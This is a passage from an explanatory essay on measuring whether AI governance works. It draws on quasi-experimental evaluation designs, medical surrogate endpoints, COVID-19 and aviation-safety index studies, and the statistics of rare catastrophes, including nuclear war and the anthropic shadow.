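| New York City's hiring law | 391 employers, with no comparison group | Whether employers published audits |
| US state laws on AI in elections | 12,977 candidates, across states and years | Amount of detectable AI content |
| EU AI Act | More than 4.2 million documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Mentions of the Act |
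| AI policies in eight jurisdictions | 72 policy documents from 2016 to 2025 | Private investment in AI |

The Hugging Face study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), can show whether developers are aware of the Act and how they refer to it, which is an early step in the results chain. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Zhang and Khanam, 2026) scored policy documents from eight jurisdictions on six dimensions and compared the scores with private AI investment. Governments that combined talk of innovation with substantial regulation consistently had high investment. This is evidence against the claim that regulation always drives investors away, although the sample is very small and a large AI industry may prompt governments to write more rules. The comparison does not show whether regulation improved safety.

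Nobody appears to have published an estimate of an AI law's effect on injuries, fraud losses or wrongful refusals. Researchers have instead studied outcomes for which they can download data.

### Simulated policies

With so little real evidence, some researchers simulate the effects of policies. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts with short stories, set in the United States about five years in the future, in which AI causes political manipulation, unemployment or sensational news. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as giving users more control over their news feeds. A language model rewrites each story with a chosen set of remedies in place. A model that the researchers had aligned with ratings from the public then scores how severe the harm is and how many people it affects in both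 versions.

In simplified form, each set of policies receives a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The researchers set the weights α, β and γ and estimate the costs themselves. For harm reduction, they give severity a weight of 0.65 and scale, the number of people affected, a weight of 0.35. A set of remedies that lowers severity from 4 to 3 and scale from 4 to 3.5 scores 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83. Political manipulation has 31 possible remedies, which can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far.

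Barnett and colleagues say that their method measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction. The model writes a story in which the policy exists and the harm has eased to some degree, so the ratings depend on how convincing the story is. The simulation can't show whether a regulator would enforce the rule, whether companies would evade it, or how many people would be hurt. It also can't reveal a side effect that the model leaves out, such as employers abandoning hiring software. The researchers intend the method for deciding which policies deserve expensive evaluation, and it seems reasonable for that.

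Paz would test a rule against simulated firms that change their behaviour to avoid it. This makes the simulation more realistic, but someone has to decide how the firms behave, which is much of what a real evaluation would try to find out.

### Designs that could work

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, sets out the main options for evaluating impact. It covers AI that the government uses, such as a chatbot on a public website, and says that few impact evaluations of such projects exist, but regulators can use most of its advice. It tells evaluators to consider experiments first, to rule them out only if they are unfeasible or inappropriate, and to plan the baseline before the project begins.

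A government can create a comparison group by phasing in a rule. The petition site Change.org did this by accident when it gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay in a difference-in-differences analysis and checked the result with synthetic control. The tool had a large effect on the petitions' text but did not make them more successful.

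Ideally, the government would decide at random where to enforce a law first. Suppose 60 companies sell hiring software, and a regulator randomly picks 30 to inspect in the first year and inspects the rest in the second. An auditor tests all 60 with matched applications before and after the first year. If the shortlisting gap between groups of applicants falls from 5 points to 3 among the inspected vendors and from 5 to 4.5 among the others, the inspections reduced it by about 1.5 points. The regulator should pick vendors rather than employers, because a vendor that fixes its software will probably fix it for all its customers. Uninspected vendors might also fix their software in anticipation, which would make inspections look less effective than they are.

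A regulator with few inspectors can't inspect every company at once, and a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing among them, though legislators may dislike treating similar companies differently, even for a year. The EU's staggered dates are a weaker substitute for a lottery. Its rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products start eight months after those for other high-risk systems, but the two groups cover such different things that it would be hard to defend the assumption that harm from both would have followed parallel trends without the rules.

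Where a rule applies only above a threshold, researchers can compare cases just above and just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If a hiring rule covered employers with at least 50 staff, those with 52 would be much like those with 48 except for the rule. The estimate would be a poor guide to the rule's effect on employers with 5,000 staff. Employers might also stay at 49 to avoid the rule, which would show up as an unusual number of them just below the threshold. The method does not work for laws on the most capable models, because these cover only a handful of developers and hardly any others are close to the threshold.

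For those laws, and for a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, process tracing is the most practical method. The researcher follows one case in detail, looks for evidence at each step between the institution's action and the result, and tests rival explanations. The UK guidance recommends related methods, including contribution analysis, when many things change at once.

Suppose the institute tests a model before release and finds that it gives dangerous help with a pathogen, and the released version refuses. To credit the institute with the change, a researcher would first check that the developer received the institute's report before changing the model. The researcher would then look for evidence that is hard to explain in any other way, such as an internal message in which the developer cites the report and delays the release until engineers have fixed the problem. The researcher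 would also check the developer's own test results, because if its staff had already found the flaw and started work on it, the institute may only have confirmed what they knew.

Process tracing doesn't produce a number, and one case may not be typical. It also needs records that companies rarely share, and both sides have reasons to give biased accounts. A developer may want credit for its own vigilance, while an institute may want credit for the fix to help secure its funding. But the method can work with a single case and no comparison group, and it doesn't require evidence that catastrophes have become less frequent. A government could make process tracing much easier by requiring developers to keep dated records of what they changed before a release and why.

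## Do governance scores predict outcomes?

Estimating how each AI law changed the number of people harmed would take years, and for many laws nobody will have the data. Activity scores such as GIRAI's are available now. They would be good enough for judging AI governance if researchers had shown that countries with higher scores go on to suffer less harm, and that raising a score reduces harm. Medicine has long experience with using substitute measures in place of outcomes. Researchers have also compared two older governance scores, for pandemic preparedness and aviation safety, with deaths and accidents.

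### Surrogates in medicine

Blood pressure is a surrogate, an early measure that researchers have tested and shown to predict the outcome that matters. Ellenberg (1993) points out in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering someone's blood pressure does nothing for how they feel that day. Doctors do it because trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. Trials of new blood pressure drugs therefore need only show that the drugs lower blood pressure, without waiting years to count heart attacks.

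Until someone has done that testing, a measure is only a proxy, and relying on a plausible proxy can kill people. Doctors knew that patients with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers gave 755 patients one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die. Their risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high.

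*Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a case similar to CAST, in which a drug for severe sepsis brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate. It adds that researchers often assume a surrogate works without testing it, partly because few datasets contain both the early measure and the final outcome.

A correlation is therefore not enough to make a surrogate valid. Patients with worse readings must later have worse outcomes, as patients with more extra heartbeats did. Treatments that improve the reading must also improve the outcome by roughly the predicted amount, which researchers can learn only from trials that measure both. And the treatments must not do much harm in other ways, unlike the drugs in CAST, which did.

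An activity indicator for AI could fail for the same reason. Suppose a law requires a person to review every loan that a bank's software refuses. The number of reviews rises from zero to 100,000 a year, but the reviewers spend ten seconds on each and nearly always agree with the software. The bank feels legally protected and uses the software for twice as many decisions. More people are then wrongly refused loans, even though the indicator has improved.

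Validation also applies only to the cases that researchers tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. Evidence that a governance score predicts harm in rich countries would likewise be weak evidence that it does so in poor ones.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

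The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, published in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index also covers health systems, compliance with international norms and the "risk environment", which includes conditions such as political stability and trust in government. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. New Zealand tied for 35th place with 54.

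Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, OECD countries that the Global Health Security Index ranked higher tended to perform worse. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 OECD countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this ranking and the index's was −0.41. The performance ranking was crude, though. New Zealand's recovery rate in the data was 124 per cent, which would mean that more people had recovered than had been infected.

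Another early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, also tested the World Health Organization's assessment of countries' defences against outbreaks. Both scores had weak positive correlations with deaths per million (0.31 and 0.37), so countries rated as better prepared tended to record slightly more deaths. The two scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82). Agreement between two indices is therefore poor evidence that either predicts outcomes, since countries may earn points on both for the same plans and laboratories.

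These studies had problems that later researchers tried to fix. Countries with strong health systems count deaths more completely, and some countries with weak testing under-reported COVID-19 deaths by a factor of 50 or more. Rich countries also have older populations, and the disease killed mainly old people. The results also depended on when researchers measured them. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic, disappeared by the end of 2020 and reached −0.55 by July 2021.

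*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known correction. It replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. It then divided each country's excess deaths by the number the country would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 18,000 excess deaths that would have had 10,000 at American rates has a ratio of 1.8, about the world average. The results for 183 countries depended heavily on these adjustments and on whose estimates of deaths were used.

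| Source of the estimates | Adjusted for | Link between GHS score and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) | Nothing further | Correlation of 0.11, which could be chance |
| IHME | Age | Correlation of −0.39 |
| IHME | Age and income | Ratio lower by 0.21 for every 5 points of score |
| World Health Organization | Age and income | Ratio higher by 0.07, which could be chance |
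| *The Economist* | Age and income | Ratio higher by 0.01, which could be chance |

A drop of 0.21 is about 12 per cent of the world average, a large benefit for five points. But the drop appears with only one of the three sets of estimates, IHME's. Ledesma and colleagues prefer that set because the other two rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which is a fair reason. Three of the eight researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they had a stake in the answer.

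Ledesma et al. (2024) isolated the effect of better counting in a follow-up study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They found no link between the index and reported cases 100 days into a country's outbreak. But when they used estimates of all infections, including unreported ones, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with a 13.5 per cent lower infection rate. Age-adjusted death rates were 15.7 per cent lower.

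### Why researchers still disagree

Studies using better data still disagree. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME's estimates and covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted for many more factors, including income, altitude, season, population density and obesity, and analysed infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died. The GHS Index and the World Health Organization's scores had no meaningful association with either. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have cut infections worldwide by 40 per cent.

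Much of the dispute is about national income. In 2024, members of Bollyky's team argued in a journal that tests of preparedness scores must account for it properly, and Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2024) responded in *Authors' reply to 'assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures'*. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, support the critics. Across 59 countries, they found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. Splitting the sample also makes a real link harder to detect, so this doesn't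 prove that preparedness was useless.

The relationship between scores and deaths also depends on geography. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions and controlled for income and corruption. On islands, the score had no meaningful relationship with excess deaths, which were low whatever the score, probably because islands could close their borders. Elsewhere, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher. New Zealand, the usual example of the index's failure, is an island country, and the index barely measured its main advantage.

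The best evidence for the index may come from a different outcome, childhood vaccination. *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) applied difference-in-differences to 191 countries. According to Boyd and colleagues' summary, higher scores prevented falls in vaccination rates during the pandemic. These rates do not directly measure COVID-19 deaths, but keeping clinics running in an emergency is a large part of what preparedness is for.

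*The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, still states that studies have found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes, and argues that economic inequality predicts outcomes instead. The GHS Index's own developers have examined what the 2019 edition left out, and point to social, political and governance variables.

General facts about a country predicted deaths better than most of the things a health ministry could do. In Ledesma and colleagues' figures, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with the age-adjusted death ratio (−0.59), and within it the effectiveness of government reached −0.60. The correlation was −0.23 for having a national emergency plan and close to zero (−0.03) for the indicator on running an emergency response. This matters for AI governance because GIRAI similarly takes 30 per cent of its score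 from general conditions such as the rule of law and peace. If its total score turned out to predict less harm from AI, those conditions might be the whole reason.

Countries record deaths better than almost anything else, yet nearly seven years after the index appeared, capable researchers using overlapping data disagree about whether it predicted deaths. Anyone who checks an AI index against a year or two of incident reports should expect an answer at least as unstable as the one Abbey and colleagues got in May 2020.

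### Aviation safety audits

Aviation is better suited to such a test because it has records of serious accidents and of flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic control. Each state gets a percentage score, which ICAO's *Effective implementation (EI)* defines as a measure of the state's ability to oversee safety and its compliance with ICAO's provisions. By the end of 2010, ICAO had audited 93 per cent of its members.

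The score is an activity indicator. ICAO flags a "significant safety concern" when a state's supervision is too weak, but its *Safety Audit Results* warns that a flag does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe. Still, in a report summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, an air safety non-profit, ICAO said that effective implementation, which the score measures, "was shown to correlate with accident rates".

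This kind of correlation would appear if audits measure something real, but also if they measure wealth. Rich countries can pay for more inspectors, and they have newer aircraft, better runways and more experienced pilots. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation sorted countries into four groups, largely by level of development, and found that the least developed were falling behind the rest of the world on deaths in air accidents.

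An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose rich countries score 85 on average and have 1 accident per million departures, while poor countries score 45 and have 5. Across all countries, ten more points go with one fewer accident per million. But suppose also that, among poor countries, those scoring 55 have the same accident rate as those scoring 35, and that accident rates don't vary with score among rich countries either. The score would then help a traveller choose an airline, but a government that raised its score by ten points would not prevent any accidents. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to compare countries with similar incomes or follow the same countries as their scores change.

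Accidents are also too rare to judge most countries individually. A country with 50,000 departures a year and a true rate of 4 accidents per million departures would have one accident every five years on average. Even regional rates are noisy. In 2012 the rate was 2.8 per million in Northern America, 2.7 in Asia and zero in Oceania, according to figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. These figures don't show that flying in Oceania carried no risk, or that Asia's much poorer states supervised their airlines as well as the United States did.

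ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* puts the average score at about 69 per cent. Accident investigation, which produces the data for checking all the other areas, was among the weakest at 56 per cent. AI regulators could easily have the same weakness, because ministers would rather have an office that publishes guidelines than one that investigates failures.

### What a test of AI governance scores would need

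The main obstacle to testing whether governance scores predict outcomes is the lack of figures on harm from AI that are comparable across countries. Incident databases don't provide them, but victim surveys with identical questions could, at least for common kinds of fraud. So could a study that submitted matched job applications to employers' hiring software in, say, 40 countries.

They would also need enough countries with different rules. With 135 countries, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.17 in either direction, so a link as strong as the age-adjusted one for the GHS Index (−0.39) would stand out. With 40 countries, that range widens to about 0.31. There are fewer independent cases than countries, since many European countries share one AI Act and most countries use the same few chatbots.

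Governments often regulate after things go wrong, so a fair test compares governance scores with harm in later years and adjusts for earlier harm. For GIRAI's second edition, which covers evidence up to September 2025, that means harm after that date. A stricter test is whether harm later fell, or rose more slowly, in countries whose scores rose. GIRAI's scoring rules changed between editions, so this would first require rescoring the older evidence under the new rules.

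Researchers should also test the policy pillar separately from GIRAI's general conditions, and compare countries with similar incomes. In the study by Jang and colleagues, differences between advanced and emerging economies accounted for much of the apparent link between GHS Index scores and deaths, even though advanced economies scored only about 11 points higher. On GIRAI, developed economies outscore developing ones by 28 points.

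### More AI, more recorded harm

Controlling for AI use is harder than controlling for income, and may matter more. Countries with high governance scores tend to be rich and connected, with people who use a lot of AI and journalists who write about it.

| | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI per year | 40 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million uses | 5 | 12 |
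| Harms | 200 | 120 |
| Share of harms recorded | 30% | 5% |
| Recorded harms | 60 | 6 |

The high-scoring country has 1.7 times as much harm from AI as the low-scoring one, but a researcher who compared incident counts would put the figure at ten times. Each use of AI is less than half as risky in the high-scoring country, so its regulator may be doing a better job even though people living there are more likely to be hurt.

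Dividing harm by use can miss part of a law's effect, because a law can reduce harm by reducing use. If employers respond to a hiring law by giving up the worst software, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but the rate of wrongful rejections per use of the remaining software might hardly change. Researchers would need to report the rate both per use and per person.

Park, Kim and Kim (2025) seem to have come closest to such a test in *AI literacy for safe deployment*. They took yearly counts of incidents and hazards from the OECD's monitor for 62 countries from 2014 to 2024 and compared them with two parts of the Global AI Index, published by the British company Tortoise. These parts measure a country's AI talent and its "operating environment", which includes institutional and regulatory conditions. Countries with more talent had more reported incidents, which the researchers attributed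 to greater exposure and better recording. The increase associated with talent was smaller in countries with a more mature operating environment.

This result mildly supports the view that governance helps. If AI expertise simply brought more AI and more reporters, there is no obvious reason for better institutions to weaken the link. But the outcome measure is the OECD's unverified count of news events. The operating environment score is also broad, so the result can't show which rules helped, or whether any did. Countries with mature institutions may have fewer AI scandals for the same reason they have fewer scandals of other kinds.

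One possible solution to that last problem is to compare different harms within one country. MIT publishes AI incidents and AI laws sorted by the risks they concern. Researchers could check whether incidents grew more slowly for the risks a country regulated than for those it did not, then compare that gap with the gap between the same risks in countries without the law. A country's wealth, press and enthusiasm for AI would affect both groups of risks, so much of their influence would cancel out. Changes in reporting could still bias the result, because a new law on deepfakes gives journalists a reason to write about deepfakes.

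## Can the historical record show that catastrophic risk has fallen?

Testing governance scores requires harm that varies between countries or years. AI catastrophes don't provide that variation, because no country has had one so far, whether it has strict rules or none. The absence of catastrophes is very weak evidence that a government's rules work, and it will stay weak for longer than most people would guess, though governments may still want to cite it.

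### What quiet years prove

If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − p in a single year and (1 − p)ⁿ over n years. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so three quiet years are likely even if the risk is very high.

To find the highest risk that fits a quiet record, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make the record a one-in-twenty fluke. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

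95 per cent upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper limit on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

California's law on the most capable AI models took effect in January 2026. If no catastrophe occurs by January 2029, those three years will rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly risks above 63 per cent, and hardly anyone thought the risk was that high.

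Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. When a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, its risk could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this rule as a reminder to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can say that the risk is probably below 1 per cent. Hospitals can pool their patients to get more evidence, but there is only one world to observe, and its record grows by one year at a time. Dividing ten years into 120 months doesn't help, because the limit of 2.5 per cent a month compounds to the same 26 per cent a year.

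Comparing two specific risks is a fairer test of the record than an upper limit, which is not a best guess. Suppose a law may have halved the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95.1 per cent if it did (0.995¹⁰) and 90.4 per cent if it didn't (0.99¹⁰). The ratio is 1.05, so a decade without a catastrophe raises the odds that the law worked by 5 per cent. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the law had worked should now put it at 51.3 per cent.

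With so little evidence, estimates of catastrophic risk depend mostly on prior beliefs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that even priors meant to express complete ignorance can give conflicting estimates. After ten years without a catastrophe, one standard prior of this kind gives a yearly risk of 8.3 per cent and another gives 4.5 per cent. They also think that using upper limits out of caution can backfire. A government that ranked dangers by the upper limits of their estimated risk would put the newest technology first simply because it had the shortest record.

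### Two thousand years

Evaluators could instead count catastrophes until they could tell an annual risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent. Over 2,000 years, the higher risk produces 20 catastrophes on average and the lower one 10. Both totals vary by chance, so suppose the evaluators conclude that the risk has halved if they count 12 or fewer. They will be wrong about 4 per cent of the time if the risk is still 1 per cent, and will detect a real halving about 79 per cent of the time. Researchers usually tolerate a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so the evaluators would need roughly 2,000 years of records.

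The 2,000-year figure applies only if the evaluators already know that the old risk was 1 per cent. If they had to measure it too, they would need about 4,000 years of records from before the law and another 4,000 from after it. The test that takes 2,000 years for this risk would take about a week for a harm that happens 1,000 times a year.

These calculations also assume a constant risk, but AI is changing quickly. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year. The chance of seven years without a catastrophe is still 88 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if the risk stays at 0.1 per cent. Seven such years therefore barely distinguish the two cases, but in the eighth year the growing risk reaches 12.8 per cent.

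Risk can also be concentrated in a few weeks. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk of nuclear war between 1955 and 2021, but only 0.13 per cent of the time. We can learn little from decades of ordinary months about how the next such month would go.

### When a few events do most of the damage

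Governments could count deaths instead of catastrophes, but an average over a few years can mislead when rare events cause most of the deaths. Suppose AI accidents kill 100 people in an ordinary year, and each year also carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a million. The long-run average is 10,100 deaths a year. A new rule halves the ordinary deaths but also leads developers to hide security flaws, which doubles the chance of the disaster. The long-run average rises to 20,050. Yet there is an 82 per cent chance of no disaster in the first ten years, and in that case officials will report that deaths from AI have fallen by half.

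*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which ranged from 1,000 battle deaths to more than 16 million in the Second World War. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α, with α about 1.53. At that value, wars with at least 10,000 deaths are only about 3.4 times as common as wars with at least 100,000, so the bigger wars account for most of the expected deaths. If the power law held for wars of any size, the average number of deaths per war would be infinite. The size of the world's population keeps the average finite, but a single very large war can still greatly raise the average of past wars.

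Clauset illustrates this by imagining a United States where people's heights follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. Most people would be tiny, including 180 million who stood 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who estimated the average from the first thousand people in a queue would probably get it badly wrong. Nobody knows whether the harm from AI disasters would follow a power law, but it could vary widely enough, since AI can crash a bus and might help someone engineer a pandemic.

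The years after the Second World War are often called the "long peace". Large wars, meaning those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, occurred about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, compared with every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. Clauset tested whether this could be chance by keeping the dates of the 95 wars and repeatedly assigning each a size drawn at random from the historical list. Of these simulated histories, 62 per cent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. The pattern would have to last about another century after 2003 to be convincing evidence of change. Even if no large wars occurred in that time, the period needed would be only a few decades shorter.

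Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) disagree with Clauset in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*. Using methods designed to detect shifts in heavy-tailed data, they found changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950 (on either side of the world wars), and in 1994. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since Clauset rules out only a dramatic change. But even with nearly two centuries of wars to study, statisticians still disagree about whether the risk fell, and a shift in the data wouldn't show whether the United Nations, trade or the atomic bomb caused it.

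### Did deterrence work, or was the world lucky?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, expected to depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, who held the same post during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that depending on it indefinitely would destroy nations. Weiner (2023) writes that the many accidents and false alarms that stopped short of war can be read to mean either that deterrence "fails safe", because cool heads and technical safeguards prevail, or that the world was lucky. Weiner credits the second reading to the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas.

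Hellman compares each year since 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. By 2021 the coin had landed on tails 66 times in a row.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 66 quiet years | Chance of a nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 52% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 8% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent. But it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by less than two to one, and much of the disagreement between Schlesinger and McNamara was over that difference. Hellman's estimate of about 1 per cent rests mainly on how close past crises came to war.

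The record is even less useful for judging treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. There was no nuclear war in the 15 years before that, counting from 1955, or in the 56 years from then to the end of 2025.

| What might have happened | Chance of all 71 quiet years |
|---|---|
| The yearly risk was always 2% | 24% |
| The treaty cut it from 2% to 1% | 42% |
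| It was always 1% | 49% |

A supporter of the treaty can point out that the record fits a halved risk better than a constant risk of 2 per cent. It fits a risk that was low all along slightly better still, because the years before 1970, when the risk was supposedly higher, were also quiet. The same would be true of any treaty or law that followed a quiet period, including AI laws, since there had been no AI catastrophe when governments passed them.

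Deterrence has the same problem with the counterfactual, since nobody can observe a Cold War without nuclear weapons. Its defenders plausibly argue that leaders fear retaliation, but the years would have been just as quiet if neither side had ever wanted a war. Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, according to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) called the risk "very real" but did not attempt to estimate its size.

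The lack of evidence can affect funding. Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* says that research on the effects of nuclear weapons is unlikely to get enough money, because people sense that the danger has mostly passed. An AI testing institute could likewise lose its budget after ten years without a catastrophe, whether or not its work had helped prevent one.

### The anthropic shadow

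People would survive most nuclear wars and record them, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical records therefore systematically understate the risk of extinction.

Historical records can understate the risk of events that few people would survive. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets like Earth, each had a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in the past million years, and the inhabitants of a planet with an eruption had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. About 500 planets had an eruption, and 50 of those still have inhabitants, as do the 500 that had no eruption. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, have an eruption on record. Inhabitants who trusted their records would put the chance at 9 per cent, when it was really 5.5 times higher. If nobody could survive an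 eruption, no inhabited planet would have one on record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly cause extinction. They prefer evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival, such as astronomers' surveys of nearby asteroids.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the most important evidence: people have survived for a long time, which is unlikely on a dangerous planet. Suppose there are a million planets with a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in each period and a million with a 9 per cent chance, and inhabitants again survive one eruption in ten. After eleven periods, about 540 of the dangerous planets and 38,500 of the safer ones are still inhabited and have exactly one eruption on record. Inhabitants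 who find one eruption in eleven periods should therefore put the odds at about 72 to 1 that they live on a safer planet, where the true rate matches the record. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel out in general, so a long record is a fair guide to the risk.

Counting planets may seem to beg the question, since there is only one Earth, and no one would be asking if it had been destroyed. The shadow's appeal comes from cases such as a fishing net with six-inch holes, which can't show whether a pond contains small fish. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. If Jill studied Earth's long history and found few eruptions, she would reasonably conclude that they were rare. Jack, her contemporary on Earth, has the same facts, so he should agree. He could not have found a fatal eruption, but that makes no difference to what his evidence supports.

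The dispute is unresolved. Thomas admits that the argument relies on contested views about how people should reason from their own existence. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the shadow and argues that three other objections to it fail. Thomas seems to have the better case, because it is hard to see why Jack and Jill should disagree when they know the same things.

Whether Thomas or Ćirković and colleagues are right hardly matters for AI. Ten years without a catastrophe raise the odds of the lower risk by 5 per cent if Thomas is right, and by between 0 and 5 per cent if Ćirković and colleagues are. Their disagreement matters much more for natural hazards. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. That record provides almost no evidence about dangers that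 people have only recently created.

### What the record can still do

Years without a catastrophe can refute high estimates of risk. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a world government. UnHerd points out that none of these had happened by 2021. A 95 per cent chance of disaster within 50 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 5.8 per cent, and 50 years without a disaster are just enough to reject that estimate at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Similarly, a 30 per cent yearly risk of an AI catastrophe implies only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 2036 without one, so anyone who holds that estimate now should lower it if the next ten years pass without a catastrophe.

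A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence about the level of risk than its absence. Ten years without a catastrophe are only about 1.1 times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as with one of 1 per cent, whereas at least one catastrophe in those years is almost 10 times as likely with the higher risk. A catastrophe would show that the safeguards had failed, but not that they had never reduced the risk, since a law that cut the yearly chance from 4 per cent to 1 per cent could still be followed by a disaster.

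Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had no fatal accidents until July 2000. It had made so few flights that a single crash that month changed it, by the usual statistics, from the safest airliner in the world to the most dangerous. The crash began with a burst tyre, and Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners.

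## What can be measured in place of catastrophes?

Concorde's burst tyres were precursor events, smaller failures that could have led to a catastrophe had other safeguards also failed. Airlines' tyre records showed a danger that did not appear in the record of fatal accidents. To find out whether catastrophic risk from AI is falling, people can look for similar warnings, model the steps that lead to a catastrophe, ask forecasters how much a policy would help, or test AI models for dangerous behaviour. These methods produce numbers within months, but somebody has to judge how each number relates to a catastrophe, and that person often works for the institution being assessed.

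### How the US nuclear regulator scores a near miss

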